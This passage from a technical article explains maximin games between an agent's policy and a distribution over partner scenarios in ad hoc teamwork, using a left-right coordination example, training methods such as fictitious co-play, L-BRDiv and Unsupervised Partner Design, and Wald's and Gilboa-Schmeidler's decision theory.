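# Maximin games between a policy and a distribution over scenarios in partially observable stochastic games

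## Partially observable games, scenarios and what each side chooses

A maximin game between a policy and a distribution over scenarios is a mathematical model of how to design an agent that must cooperate with partners it has never met, when nobody can say how likely each kind of partner is. The designer chooses a policy, which is a rule for how the agent acts. An imagined opponent, usually called nature, chooses the probability of each kind of partner to make the policy perform as badly as possible. The designer wants the policy whose worst-case performance is best. Nature is only a device for reasoning about the designer's ignorance of these probabilities.

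This problem, in which only the newcomer can adjust to its partner, is called ad hoc teamwork. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed it as a challenge to AI researchers in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. In their opening example, someone falls off a bicycle in a foreign park and several strangers run over to help, but none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training. Rescue robots sent to an earthquake by different groups would face the same difficulty, as would a program that has to work with old software nobody can change any more.

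Stone and colleagues also proposed a procedure for comparing two candidate agents. An evaluator samples a task, draws a competent team at random from a pool, replaces a randomly chosen member with a candidate and records the team's score. After many repetitions for both candidates, the one with the higher total wins. The procedure therefore favors the agent that does better on average under the probability distribution used for the random draws. Yet they also wrote that a successful agent "must perform well with any set of teammates", which is a different requirement, because an agent can have the best average and still fail completely with one uncommon partner.

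Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) address the demand that an agent work with any set of teammates in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They assume that the designer knows nothing about which partners will turn up or how often, and they train the agent against the least favourable distribution. They adapted the idea from *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Buening et al., 2023), replacing a single agent's uncertainty about its environment with uncertainty about its partners. They keep three conditions from earlier work on ad hoc teamwork: the agent has no prior agreement with its partners, the designer does not control them, and everyone's goals overlap at least partly.

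### A two-action example

In a small example of the difficulty, an agent and its partner each go left or right once, at the same time. The agent earns 1 if both go left, 0.5 if both go right, and nothing if they go different ways. The partner either always goes left or always goes right, and the agent cannot see which before it moves.

| | Partner always goes left | Partner always goes right |
|---|---|---|
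| Agent goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes right | 0 | 0.5 |

The designer can choose only the probability $p$ that the agent goes left. If the designer knew what share of partners go left, choosing $p$ would take a simple calculation. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the designer wants to guard against, and because the payoffs are unequal (1 and 0.5), different aims lead to different values of $p$.

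### The game, its histories and its policies

Realistic cases last longer than one move, and the players see only part of what is going on. The standard model is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. Villin and colleagues call it a partially observable Markov game, which is the same object. With $m$ players it has these components:

- A finite set $S$ of states. A state contains everything about the world that bears on what happens next.
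- An initial distribution $b_0$, from which chance draws the first state.
- A finite set $A$ of actions. At each step all players act at once, which gives a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$.
- A transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- A finite set $X$ of observations, with a function $O$: in state $s$, player $i$ sees only $O(s, i)$.
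- A reward function $\rho(s, \mathbf{a}, i)$, the reward of player $i$ at that step.
- A horizon $T$, the number of steps after which play stops.

The notation follows Villin and colleagues but adds the initial distribution, which their list leaves implicit. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, state it explicitly and also let observations be random and depend on the joint action. Making observations a function of the state alone is just as general, since the modeller can include each player's latest noisy observation in the state. Villin and colleagues also assume that swapping the players' seats leaves the game unchanged, so the agent can take any seat.

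A player's history at step $t$ is the sequence of what it has seen and done so far, $h_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_t)$. A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action based only on the history. A deterministic policy always picks the same action after a given history. Because $S$, $A$, $X$ and $T$ are all finite, there are finitely many histories and deterministic policies, but both numbers grow fast. With four possible observations, two actions and three steps, there are 292 histories and therefore $2^{292}$ deterministic policies.

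An agent can randomise its action at every step, as a policy $\pi$ does, or it can use a mixed policy, which means drawing a deterministic policy at random before play and following it throughout. For a single player who forgets nothing, a mixed policy can reproduce the behaviour of any policy that randomises at each step, a result that Bernstein and colleagues take from the game theorist Harold Kuhn. When several players run the same mixed policy, it matters whether they share one draw or each make their own.

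Histories are important in ad hoc teamwork because a partner's behaviour is often the only clue to who the partner is. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma against partners drawn from a large random pool, with no labels identifying them. When they tested such an agent against particular fixed strategies, it worked out a good reply within the episode. Its parameters did not change during play, so it adapted entirely through the way its policy used the history.

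Several older models are special cases of the POSG. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a POSG with one player. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a POMDP in which that player sees the whole state at every step. A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a POSG in which several players all receive the same reward.

| Model | Players | What a player sees | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
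| MDP | one | the whole state | one function |
| POMDP | one | its observation | one function |
| Stochastic game | several | the whole state | a function for each player |
| Dec-POMDP | several | its own observation | one function for everybody |
| POSG | any number | its own observation | a function for each player |

Going from one player to several changes more than the table shows. In a POMDP, the player can summarize its history as a belief, a probability for each state given what it has seen and done, and then plan as if the belief were a visible state. A POSG has no such common belief to plan with, as Bernstein and colleagues point out, because the players have seen different things.

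### Focal players, background players and scenarios

A POSG does not distinguish the players being designed from the others. That distinction comes from Melting Pot, a suite of test games that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built to measure how trained agents cope with unfamiliar players. They motivate the distinction with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and cannot know whether its cars will be a few among human drivers or the majority on the road. The mix could also change from one day to the next if a competitor recalls its product.

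In their terms, a *substrate* is the physical game, including its map, objects and rules. A *background population* supplies the players the researcher does not control, and the *focal* players are the ones being tested. A *scenario* is a substrate plus a background population. Researchers may train their agents on the substrate as much as they like, but the agents never meet the background players before the test and stop learning once it begins. The score is the average return of the focal players alone.

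Leibo and colleagues call it resident mode when focal players are in the majority and visitor mode when they are in the minority. Another kind of test has no background players and fills every seat with the same policy, which shows what happens when everyone adopts it. The original suite had over 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged it to more than 250 scenarios on more than 50 substrates and let players have different roles, with different actions and views of the game.

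Villin and colleagues tighten this into a definition. A scenario is a pair

$$\sigma = (c, \boldsymbol{\pi}^b), \qquad \boldsymbol{\pi}^b = (\pi^b_1, \dots, \pi^b_{m-c}),$$

where $c$ is the number of focal players and the list names a policy for each remaining seat. All $c$ focal players are copies of the policy under design. (Melting Pot is looser: it draws each focal player separately from a trained population, so they may differ.) Given a finite background population $\mathcal{B}$, the set $\Sigma(\mathcal{B})$ contains every scenario with at least one focal copy and with policies from $\mathcal{B}$ in the other seats, repeats allowed. The scenario with $c = m$, in which the policy meets only itself, is the self-play scenario.

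Counting them is easy. With $c$ copies there are $m - c$ seats to fill and $|\mathcal{B}|$ candidates for each, so

$$|\Sigma(\mathcal{B})| = \sum_{c=1}^{m} |\mathcal{B}|^{m-c}.$$

With two players, 10 background policies give 10 + 1 = 11 scenarios, as in the two-cook kitchen game Villin and colleagues used for their larger experiments. With five players, they give 10,000 + 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 11,111 scenarios.

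The count treats different orderings of the same partners as separate scenarios. Since seats are interchangeable, only 1,001 of the 11,111 are distinct. The duplicates do not change which scenario is worst, but they do affect the uniform distribution, which is less neutral than it may look. With five players, it puts 90% of its weight on scenarios with a single focal copy and 1/11,111 on self-play. Villin and colleagues also allow a smaller set of scenarios when that suits the game, such as only those with $c = 1$. The left-right example uses that smaller set, with two background policies and two scenarios.

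The definition limits nature to scenarios that the designer has listed. Villin and colleagues train on one background population and keep another hidden for testing, as Melting Pot does, so nature cannot choose a partner who resembles nobody in the training population.

### From a scenario to a smaller game

Once a scenario has named the background policies, those players have nothing left to decide. They behave like weather, or like any other part of the surroundings that follows known probabilities. An $m$-player game with $c$ focal copies should therefore shrink to a $c$-player game. Leibo and colleagues carry out the reduction by averaging over what the background players might do, and Villin and colleagues write the new transition function as

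$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}^f) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^b} P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}^f, \mathbf{a}^b) \prod_{j} \pi^b_j(a^b_j \mid h_j),$$

where $\mathbf{a}^f$ holds the actions of the focal copies, $\mathbf{a}^b$ those of the background players, and $h_j$ is the history of background player $j$.

This formula has a gap because the right-hand side depends on the histories $h_j$, but the left-hand side does not include them. For example, if the left-right game is repeated with a partner who copies the agent's previous action, going left gives a reward of 1 if the agent went left in the previous round and 0 if it went right. The state of the world is the same in every round, so the reward cannot be written as a function of only the state and the current action.

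The repair is to fold the partners' memory into the state. It goes as follows.

1. Replace the state $s$ by an enlarged state $\bar{s} = (s, h_1, \dots, h_{m-c})$, which records what every background player has seen and done.
2. When the focal copies choose $\mathbf{a}^f$, let each background player draw its action from $\pi^b_j(\cdot \mid h_j)$. The enlarged state contains $h_j$, so these probabilities are now well defined.
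3. Draw the next world state $s'$ from $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}^f, \mathbf{a}^b)$, and extend each background history by that player's own action and its new observation $O(s', j)$.
4. Give each focal copy its expected reward, averaged over the background actions with the same probabilities.
5. Leave the focal copies' observations as they were. They see $O(s, i)$ and never the partners' histories.

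For an enlarged next state whose histories extend the old ones by the actions $\mathbf{a}^b$ and the right observations, the transition probability is

$$\bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}, \mathbf{a}^f) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}^f, \mathbf{a}^b) \prod_j \pi^b_j(a^b_j \mid h_j),$$

and it is zero for every other next state. The sum has gone because the new histories already reveal which actions the background players took. The result is a proper POSG with $c$ players, and it is finite because the horizon is. The same device appears in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021), which embeds a game with memory in a game with a larger state space.

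With one focal copy, the smaller game has a single player and is a POMDP. The agent does not know which scenario it is in, so the modeller also adds the scenario to the state. Chance draws $\sigma$ from the scenario distribution $\beta$ before the first step, and $\sigma$ then stays fixed. The hidden state is now $(\sigma, s, h_1, \dots, h_{m-1})$, which includes who the partners are. The agent starts with $\beta$ as its belief about its partners and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after every observation. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to build an ad hoc agent, with a separate POMDP for each combination of task and teammates and a running probability for each. The teammates react only to the current state, so their histories do not need to be stored.

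In a repeated left-right game, an agent that sees its partner's first move knows the partner's habit from the second round on. In the one-shot version, the agent gets no evidence and has only its initial belief to go by. The choice of $\beta$ therefore matters most when play is short or partners are hard to tell apart.

Villin and colleagues describe the smaller game with two or more focal copies as a Dec-POMDP with the extra constraint that the players are copies. It is not a POMDP, because the copies share an aim but each acts on its own history. Any change the designer makes to the policy also changes how the other copies behave, so some of the agent's co-players change while the designer is still adjusting the policy to them.

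### Utility, regret and the order of play

The score of a policy in a scenario is the expected total reward of the focal copies, averaged over the copies:

$$U(\pi, \sigma) = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}\big( \rho(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, i) \big).$$

This utility is the Melting Pot score, which leaves out the background players' rewards. Agapiou and colleagues explain that all players' rewards in a zero-sum game always add up to zero, so the total would not distinguish good agents from bad ones. They suggest measuring the background players' return separately to detect agents that do well at others' expense. In the kitchen game, neither cook can gain at the other's expense, because both get the same reward for each soup.

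Utilities are hard to compare across scenarios, since some partners make a high score impossible for anyone. Regret corrects for this by measuring the shortfall from the best that any policy could do there:

$$R(\pi, \sigma) = U^*(\sigma) - U(\pi, \sigma), \qquad U^*(\sigma) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', \sigma).$$

The maximum lets the designer tailor the comparison policy $\pi'$ to the scenario, an advantage the real agent lacks. In the left-right example, the best attainable utility is 1 with a left-goer and 0.5 with a right-goer. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ gets utility $p$ with a left-goer and $0.5(1-p)$ with a right-goer, so its regrets are $1-p$ and $0.5p$.

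When nature draws the scenario from $\beta$, the policy's utility is the weighted average $U(\pi, \beta) = \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma)$. The designer wants this number high and nature wants it low, which gives the maximin game:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\beta} \; U(\pi, \beta).$$

Reading the formula from left to right, the designer commits to a policy, and nature replies with the distribution that is worst for that policy. A policy that solves the problem is called a maximin-utility policy. Before it replies, nature sees the policy, including any probabilities in it, but not the outcomes of the agent's coin tosses. If nature could see those too, randomising would not protect the agent.

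A nature that moves second has no need of a real mixture. A weighted average can never fall below the smallest of the numbers that go into it, and nature reaches the smallest by putting all the weight on one scenario where the policy does worst. Hence

$$\min_{\beta} U(\pi, \beta) = \min_{\sigma} U(\pi, \sigma).$$

Suppose the left-right agent tosses a fair coin. It earns 0.5 on average with a left-goer and 0.25 with a right-goer. If a share $\beta$ of the partners are left-goers, it earns $0.25 + 0.25\beta$, so nature does best by sending only right-goers. The policy that solves the maximin game therefore also maximizes the lowest utility over single scenarios, and a designer who cares only about the worst partner can state the problem without probabilities.

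When nature has to commit first, as in $\min_\beta \max_\pi U(\pi, \beta)$, it usually does better with a mixture than with a single scenario, because the designer can tailor the policy to a single scenario. If nature announces only left-goers, the agent goes left and earns 1, and if it announces only right-goers, the agent goes right and earns 0.5. If nature mixes the two, the designer does not know which kind of partner the agent will meet. Villin and colleagues have the two sides move simultaneously, because the designer does not know the real distribution of partners and that distribution does not depend on the policy. The designer does at least as well moving second as moving first, because it can respond to nature's choice. If both orders give the same number, that number is the value of the game.

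Designers who reject this maximin game can still use the same scenarios and utilities. They can replace utility with regret and look for $\min_\pi \max_\sigma R(\pi, \sigma)$, restrict nature to distributions near a best guess, or remove the opponent and fix $\beta$ themselves.

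## The case for a fixed distribution and varied partners

The simplest response to unknown partners is to fix one scenario distribution $\beta$, usually the uniform one, and train the policy that does best on average under it. Villin and colleagues describe this as common practice, and they use the uniform version, the population best response, as a baseline in their prisoner's dilemma and cooking experiments. With $\beta$ fixed, the designer has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and can focus on finding a wide range of training partners. This approach suits cases where agents fail mostly because they never trained with anyone like their new partner, but it is less suitable if they fail because training gave such partners too little weight.

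### The best policy for one distribution

A policy that maximizes $U(\pi, \beta)$ for a fixed $\beta$ is Bayes-optimal for that $\beta$. When every scenario has a single focal copy, some deterministic policy is always Bayes-optimal. The agent's policy is equivalent to a mixed policy that draws each deterministic policy $d$ with some probability $\phi(d)$, so its utility is

$$U(\phi, \beta) = \sum_{d} \phi(d)\, U(d, \beta).$$

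A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the designer can put all the weight on the best $d$ without lowering the average. Planning backwards gives the same result. At the last step, the agent has a belief about its partner, based on $\beta$ and its history, and some action has the highest expected reward under that belief. At each earlier step, some action is best given what the agent will do later. Randomising at any step could only mix in actions that are no better.

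The argument can fail when a scenario has several copies of the policy that randomise separately. Suppose two copies see the same thing and earn 1 only if they choose different actions. Under any deterministic policy they choose the same action and earn nothing, but if each chooses by tossing its own fair coin, they earn 0.5 on average.

In the left-right example there is only one copy. Under the uniform distribution, an agent that goes left with probability $p$ earns

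$$0.5 \cdot p + 0.5 \cdot 0.5(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.25p,$$

so it should always go left. It then earns 0.5 on average, but its worst case is 0, because it never coordinates with a right-goer. The designer doesn't need to know the exact mix of partners to reach this answer, since always going left is best whenever left-goers make up more than a third of them.

If the game lasts ten rounds and the agent sees its partner's moves, the Bayes-optimal policy for the uniform distribution goes left once and then copies what the partner did. It earns the full 10 with a left-goer and 4.5 out of a possible 5 with a right-goer, so a wrong guess about $\beta$ loses only one round's reward. If the designer had excluded right-goers from training, nothing would have taught the agent to switch, and it might go left ten times with a right-goer and earn nothing.

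### From self-play to measured diversity

An agent that trains only with copies of itself tends to learn habits that work with nobody else. One remedy is to record how people play and train with a model of them, but collecting the recordings is expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed fictitious co-play, which needs no human data. They trained a population of agents by self-play, saved each one at several points during its training, and trained a new agent as a best response to the whole collection. The early versions are less skilled than the late ones, so the new agent meets partners who vary in ability as well as habits. In a two-player cooking game, it scored significantly higher with unfamiliar agents and with people than agents trained by self-play, by population play (in which a group of agents learn together) or with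 a model of human players. The human players also preferred it.

Fictitious co-play leaves the variety of habits to chance, because separate self-play runs may settle on the same one. Lupu and colleagues (2021) made variety part of the training objective with trajectory diversity. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in an episode. As *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains, the measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the trajectories that the policies produce. If policy $i$ produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $P_i(\tau)$, and $\bar{P}$ is the average of the $n$ distributions, it is

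$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{\tau} P_i(\tau) \log \frac{P_i(\tau)}{\bar{P}(\tau)}.$$

This is zero when all the policies produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. It reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when an observer could always tell from one episode which policy produced it. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) pursues the same aim with a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of the population's behaviour. Its final agent draws partners according to learning progress rather than uniformly.

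Policies can differ in ways that don't matter. *Diverse Conventions* gives the example of cooks who do the same job but take different routes through a kitchen. A partner has no reason to treat them differently, but a measure of trajectory diversity that ignores reward cannot detect that. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) tested trajectory diversity inside another training method, where it performed about as well as a simpler measure based on action probabilities.

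More recent evidence weighs against maximizing diversity for its own sake. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built partners with quality-diversity algorithms, which search for many good solutions that differ from one another. This produced the most behaviourally diverse population in Overcooked, a benchmark based on the cooking video game, but the agent trained on it coordinated worse with unseen partners. Across several diversity metrics, training diversity was not a good indicator of performance.

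### Covering the best responses

Perhaps the partners in a pool should require different best responses, and not just behave differently. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024) made this idea precise in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner policy, and the minimum coverage set is the smallest such set.

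In the one-shot left-right game, a partner can go left with any probability $q$ from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many possible partners. Going left is a best response if $q$ is at least a third, and going right is if $q$ is at most a third. The minimum coverage set therefore has two members, "always left" and "always right". Adding many partners who go left between 90% and 100% of the time would give the agent no new best response to learn.

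Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, looks for such a set by training $K$ partners $\nu^1, \dots, \nu^K$ together with $K$ candidate replies $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^K$. It maximizes the total utility of the matched pairs,

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{K} U(\pi^i, \nu^i),$$

subject to two conditions for every $i \neq j$:

$$U(\pi^j, \nu^i) + \tau \le U(\pi^i, \nu^i), \qquad U(\pi^i, \nu^j) + \tau \le U(\pi^i, \nu^i).$$

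Each matched pair must outscore every mismatched pair that shares one of its members by a margin $\tau > 0$. Without these conditions, the best solution with $K = 2$ in the left-right game would be two identical pairs that both go left, for a total of 2. The conditions rule this out because each pair's reply would do just as well with the other pair's partner. One pair therefore has to go right, which lowers the total to 1.5.

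The algorithm handles the conditions with Lagrange multipliers, penalty weights that it adjusts during training, so the designer has less to tune by hand. The designer then keeps the $K$ partners and trains the final agent with them. In two-player cooperative problems, Rahman and colleagues found that L-BRDiv produced more robust agents than earlier ways of generating partners and discovered more members of the coverage set.

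One weakness is that a partner can meet the conditions by sabotaging play with everyone except its own match. Rahman and colleagues leave discouraging such policies, and extending the method to games with more than two players, to future work. Any pool is also limited by what the agent knows about its partner. Always-left and always-right partners cover the one-shot left-right game completely, but the agent must still choose $p$ without knowing which one it has met. Coverage helps most when the agent can identify its partner early enough to use the right reply.

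### Generating partners during training

All these methods build a pool first and train the agent afterwards. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) create partners from the agent itself, without a pool. They extend an earlier method, E3T, in which the partner follows the agent's current policy but takes a random action a fixed fraction of the time. The right fraction differs between kitchen layouts, and E3T requires setting it by hand.

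Unsupervised Partner Design replaces the fixed fraction with a search that repeats throughout training:

1. Draw a number $\varepsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The new partner will act randomly with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise follow the agent's current policy.
2. Decide what "randomly" means for this partner. Sometimes all actions are equally likely. Otherwise, draw the action probabilities themselves at random, from a Dirichlet distribution, so that the partner has a lasting preference for, say, moving left or standing still.
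3. Play several trial episodes with the partner and compute the variance of the returns.
4. After testing many partners, keep those with the highest variance and train the agent with them for a while. Then start again.

In the main experiments they generated 8,192 partners, played ten trial episodes with each and kept 512. They refreshed the selection every four training loops.

The variance serves as a learnability score. The idea comes from *No Regrets* (2024), which trains a single agent on levels it solves sometimes but not always. If the agent succeeds with probability $s$, the score is $s(1-s)$, which is zero when it always fails or always succeeds and highest when it succeeds half the time. Variance extends this to games with more than two possible returns. As the agent improves, the training distribution therefore shifts towards partners the agent can learn from rather than towards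 the worst ones.

These can be different partners. Suppose a designer applied the same score to the left-right game. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ would have a return variance of $p(1-p)$ with a left-goer and a quarter of that with a right-goer, because the reward at stake is half as large. If the designer kept only the higher-scoring partner, the agent would never train with right-goers. Once it always went left, its return variance with right-goers would be zero, although it could gain 0.5 by changing its reply.

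In preliminary experiments, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried selecting the hardest partners, the ones with the lowest average return. In Overcooked, the selected partners acted almost entirely at random, and learning stagnated. The researchers attribute this to their open-ended generator, which has no limit on how useless a partner can be. A finite pool of trained partners has such a limit, so their result is stronger evidence against an unrestricted adversary than against the maximin game over such a pool.

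The main test covered five standard Overcooked layouts, with six training runs per method. Each layout had four to nine unfamiliar partners, including agents trained to be competent but incompatible with others, planning programs modelled on human habits, cooks that did only part of the job, and partners that acted randomly or stood still. The table gives the average returns over the five layouts.

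| Method | Source of training partners | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of the agent | 40.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | Pool of 48 | 45.2 |
| Maximum entropy population | Pool of 48 | 67.8 |
| E3T | The agent's policy with a fixed share of random actions | 76.8 |
| Unsupervised Partner Design, no action preferences | Generated and selected | 85.6 |
| Unsupervised Partner Design, no selection | Generated, drawn at random | 90.0 |
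| Unsupervised Partner Design, full | Generated and selected | 94.4 |

The second-best result, 90.0, came from drawing generated partners at random, without any learnability score. This is close to the fixed-distribution approach, since the probabilities of $\varepsilon$ and of the action preferences never change, although the partners improve along with the agent. Three quarters of the gain over E3T came from this wider range of partners and a quarter from selecting among them. The 4.4 points added by selection are smaller than the standard deviation of either method's score (11.0 without selection and 8.1 with it). In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, the full method scored 48.7, lower than fictitious co-play at 50.6.

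Twelve people then played a total of 144 games with four of the agents, without knowing which was which. The agent from Unsupervised Partner Design earned significantly higher returns than those from self-play, the maximum entropy population and E3T. The players also rated it as more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. The study was small and didn't include fictitious co-play.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also varied the kitchen layout and the partner together, using small random layouts from the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge benchmark. Selecting pairs of layout and partner by a rescaled variance gave an average return of 58.9, compared with 49.9 for drawing both at random. The version they presented at ICML 2026 adds a third test game, Level-Based Foraging.

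Their generator still produces partners who differ in only a few ways. They acknowledge that it mainly captures differences in competence and simple action preferences, and they suggest richer generators for partners with different goals or intentions. The main results are also averages over the test partners, so an agent can score well overall and still do badly with a particular partner.

### Whether a guarantee for one distribution is enough

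The main objection to training on a fixed distribution is that, as Villin and colleagues put it, a policy trained for a fixed prior has the highest utility only for that prior. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats a significant gap between training and deployment partners as a defining feature of zero-shot coordination. With ten background policies and two players, the uniform distribution gives each of the 11 scenarios a weight of 1/11. If all scenarios have the same maximum score and no scores are negative, an agent could score zero with one partner and lose at most 1/11 of the highest possible average. If that partner were the usual one in deployment, the agent would fail most of the time.

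The guarantee doesn't vanish as soon as the distribution changes, though. If a policy's utilities across the scenarios span a range of width $D$, then

$$U(\pi, \beta') \ge U(\pi, \beta) - D \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\sigma} |\beta'(\sigma) - \beta(\sigma)|.$$

In the left-right game, an agent that always goes left loses 0.25 if the share of left-goers falls from a half to a quarter. A designer who roughly knows the true mix may accept that risk, but one who has no idea of the mix can't use the bound, because the distance between the two distributions could be anything up to 1.

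A defender of fixed distributions can answer that the worst case over an arbitrary pool is no better founded than a fixed distribution. Villin and colleagues built their background population by training policies with different degrees of concern for others and different aversions to loss, in groups of various sizes. They concede that this choice "remains arbitrary", so the worst case is only the worst within the pool they chose to build.

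The list can also distort the maximin answer badly. Suppose the designer adds to the left-right game a partner with whom the agent earns 0 whatever it does. Every policy now has a worst-case utility of 0, so the maximin criterion ranks good and bad policies equally. Under the uniform distribution, always going left remains best, though its average drops from 0.5 to 1/3.

But duplicates in the pool can also distort the best policy for the uniform distribution. With one left-goer and three identical right-goers, that policy switches to always going right, although the extra right-goers are no evidence about which partners will appear in deployment.

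The reply is right that both approaches depend on the pool of partners, but they depend on it in different ways. A maximin-utility policy keeps its minimum score for any mix of the listed partners, while a policy trained on the uniform distribution can score below that minimum for some mixes.

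## The case for maximising utility under the worst distribution

A designer who cannot justify any particular $\beta$ can prepare for the least favourable one. Statisticians developed this idea in the 1940s, and economists later worked out which preferences would lead someone to act on it.

### Wald's games against nature

Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats statistical problems as zero-sum games between a statistician and nature. In one example, an inspector must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods without knowing what proportion is defective. Checking every unit would cost too much, so the inspector checks a sample, perhaps in several stages, and decides after each stage whether to continue. Wald calls a complete rule for sampling, stopping, and accepting or rejecting the lot a decision function. Its risk, which depends on the true proportion of defectives, is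 the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of inspection.

If the inspector had a prior distribution for that proportion, the natural choice would be the rule with the lowest average risk, which Wald calls a Bayes solution. But he pointed out that many problems have no prior distribution, and that when there is one, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. For these cases he recommended the minimax solution, the rule whose highest risk is as low as possible. He claimed only that it "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution".

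A prior is *least favourable* if it maximises the lowest average risk that the statistician can achieve against it. Wald showed that under fairly weak conditions a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution for a least favourable prior. In the game, this prior is nature's mixed strategy. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Statistical game*, uses that term for any probability measure over the processes nature could choose.

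Kleine Buening and colleagues credit James Berger's 1985 textbook on statistical decision theory with the step from here to a "minimax-Bayes" method. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, first tried to apply it to an agent that does not know which Markov decision process it is in. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) then studied the general problem in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*. The move to Markov decision processes matters because an agent's actions affect what happens next, whereas an inspector's sampling does not change the goods. Villin and colleagues replaced the unknown environment with unknown partners.

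| | Statistics | Reinforcement learning | Ad hoc teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the true distribution of the data | the decision process | the scenario |
| Designer's choice | a decision function | a policy | a policy |
| Nature's choice | a prior over distributions | a prior over decision processes | the scenario distribution $\beta$ |

The least favourable prior need not be uniform. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown chances of winning, and found that the worst prior changed with the number of machines and the weight the agent gave to future rewards. They measured regret, but the left-right game also has a non-uniform worst distribution for utility.

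### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, showed that maximising expected utility under the worst prior follows from a short list of conditions on a person's preferences, so the rule need not be mere pessimism.

The case begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in an unknown proportion. Correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays \$100. People tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this. Someone who prefers urn A for a bet on black must think black has less than an even chance in urn B, and by the same reasoning must think red does too.

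The preference makes sense for someone who considers a range of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If urn B might contain any mix, a bet on it is worth nothing and a bet on urn A is worth \$50. If urn B must contain between 40 and 60 black balls, a bet on it is worth \$40.

In the model, an *act* assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. For ad hoc teamwork, the state is the scenario and the act is a policy. The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has these conditions:

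1. **Weak order.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. **Certainty independence.** Mixing two acts in the same proportion with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state, never changes their ranking.
3. **Continuity.** If $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and another is worse.
4. **Monotonicity.** An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
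5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If the person is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A person's preferences satisfy all five exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that the person ranks every act $f$ by

$$\min_{P \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

A sixth condition, that the person is not indifferent between all acts, makes $C$ unique.

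The second condition is weaker than its counterpart in ordinary expected utility, which requires the ranking to survive mixing with *any* act. Suppose the designer of the left-right agent considers every mix of partners possible. "Always left" and "always right" both have a worst case of 0, so the designer is indifferent between them. Mixing each half and half with "always right" leaves "always right" unchanged but turns "always left" into a fair coin toss, which guarantees 0.25. The designer now prefers the coin toss, so mixing has changed the ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to the stronger requirement because it ignores hedging, and an agent that randomises is hedging between two kinds of partner.

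The theorem doesn't fully justify the maximin game, though, because it establishes only that some set $C$ exists, and $C$ could contain just one distribution. A designer who maximizes average utility under a fixed $\beta$ therefore satisfies all five conditions too. Wald's criterion follows only if $C$ is interpreted as the set of all distributions that might be true, as Gilboa and Schmeidler do in their second reading of the result. For the maximin game, this set contains every $\beta$ over the listed scenarios. The axioms can't justify such a large set, so the designer has to argue separately that nothing is known about how common each partner is.

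### Three guarantees

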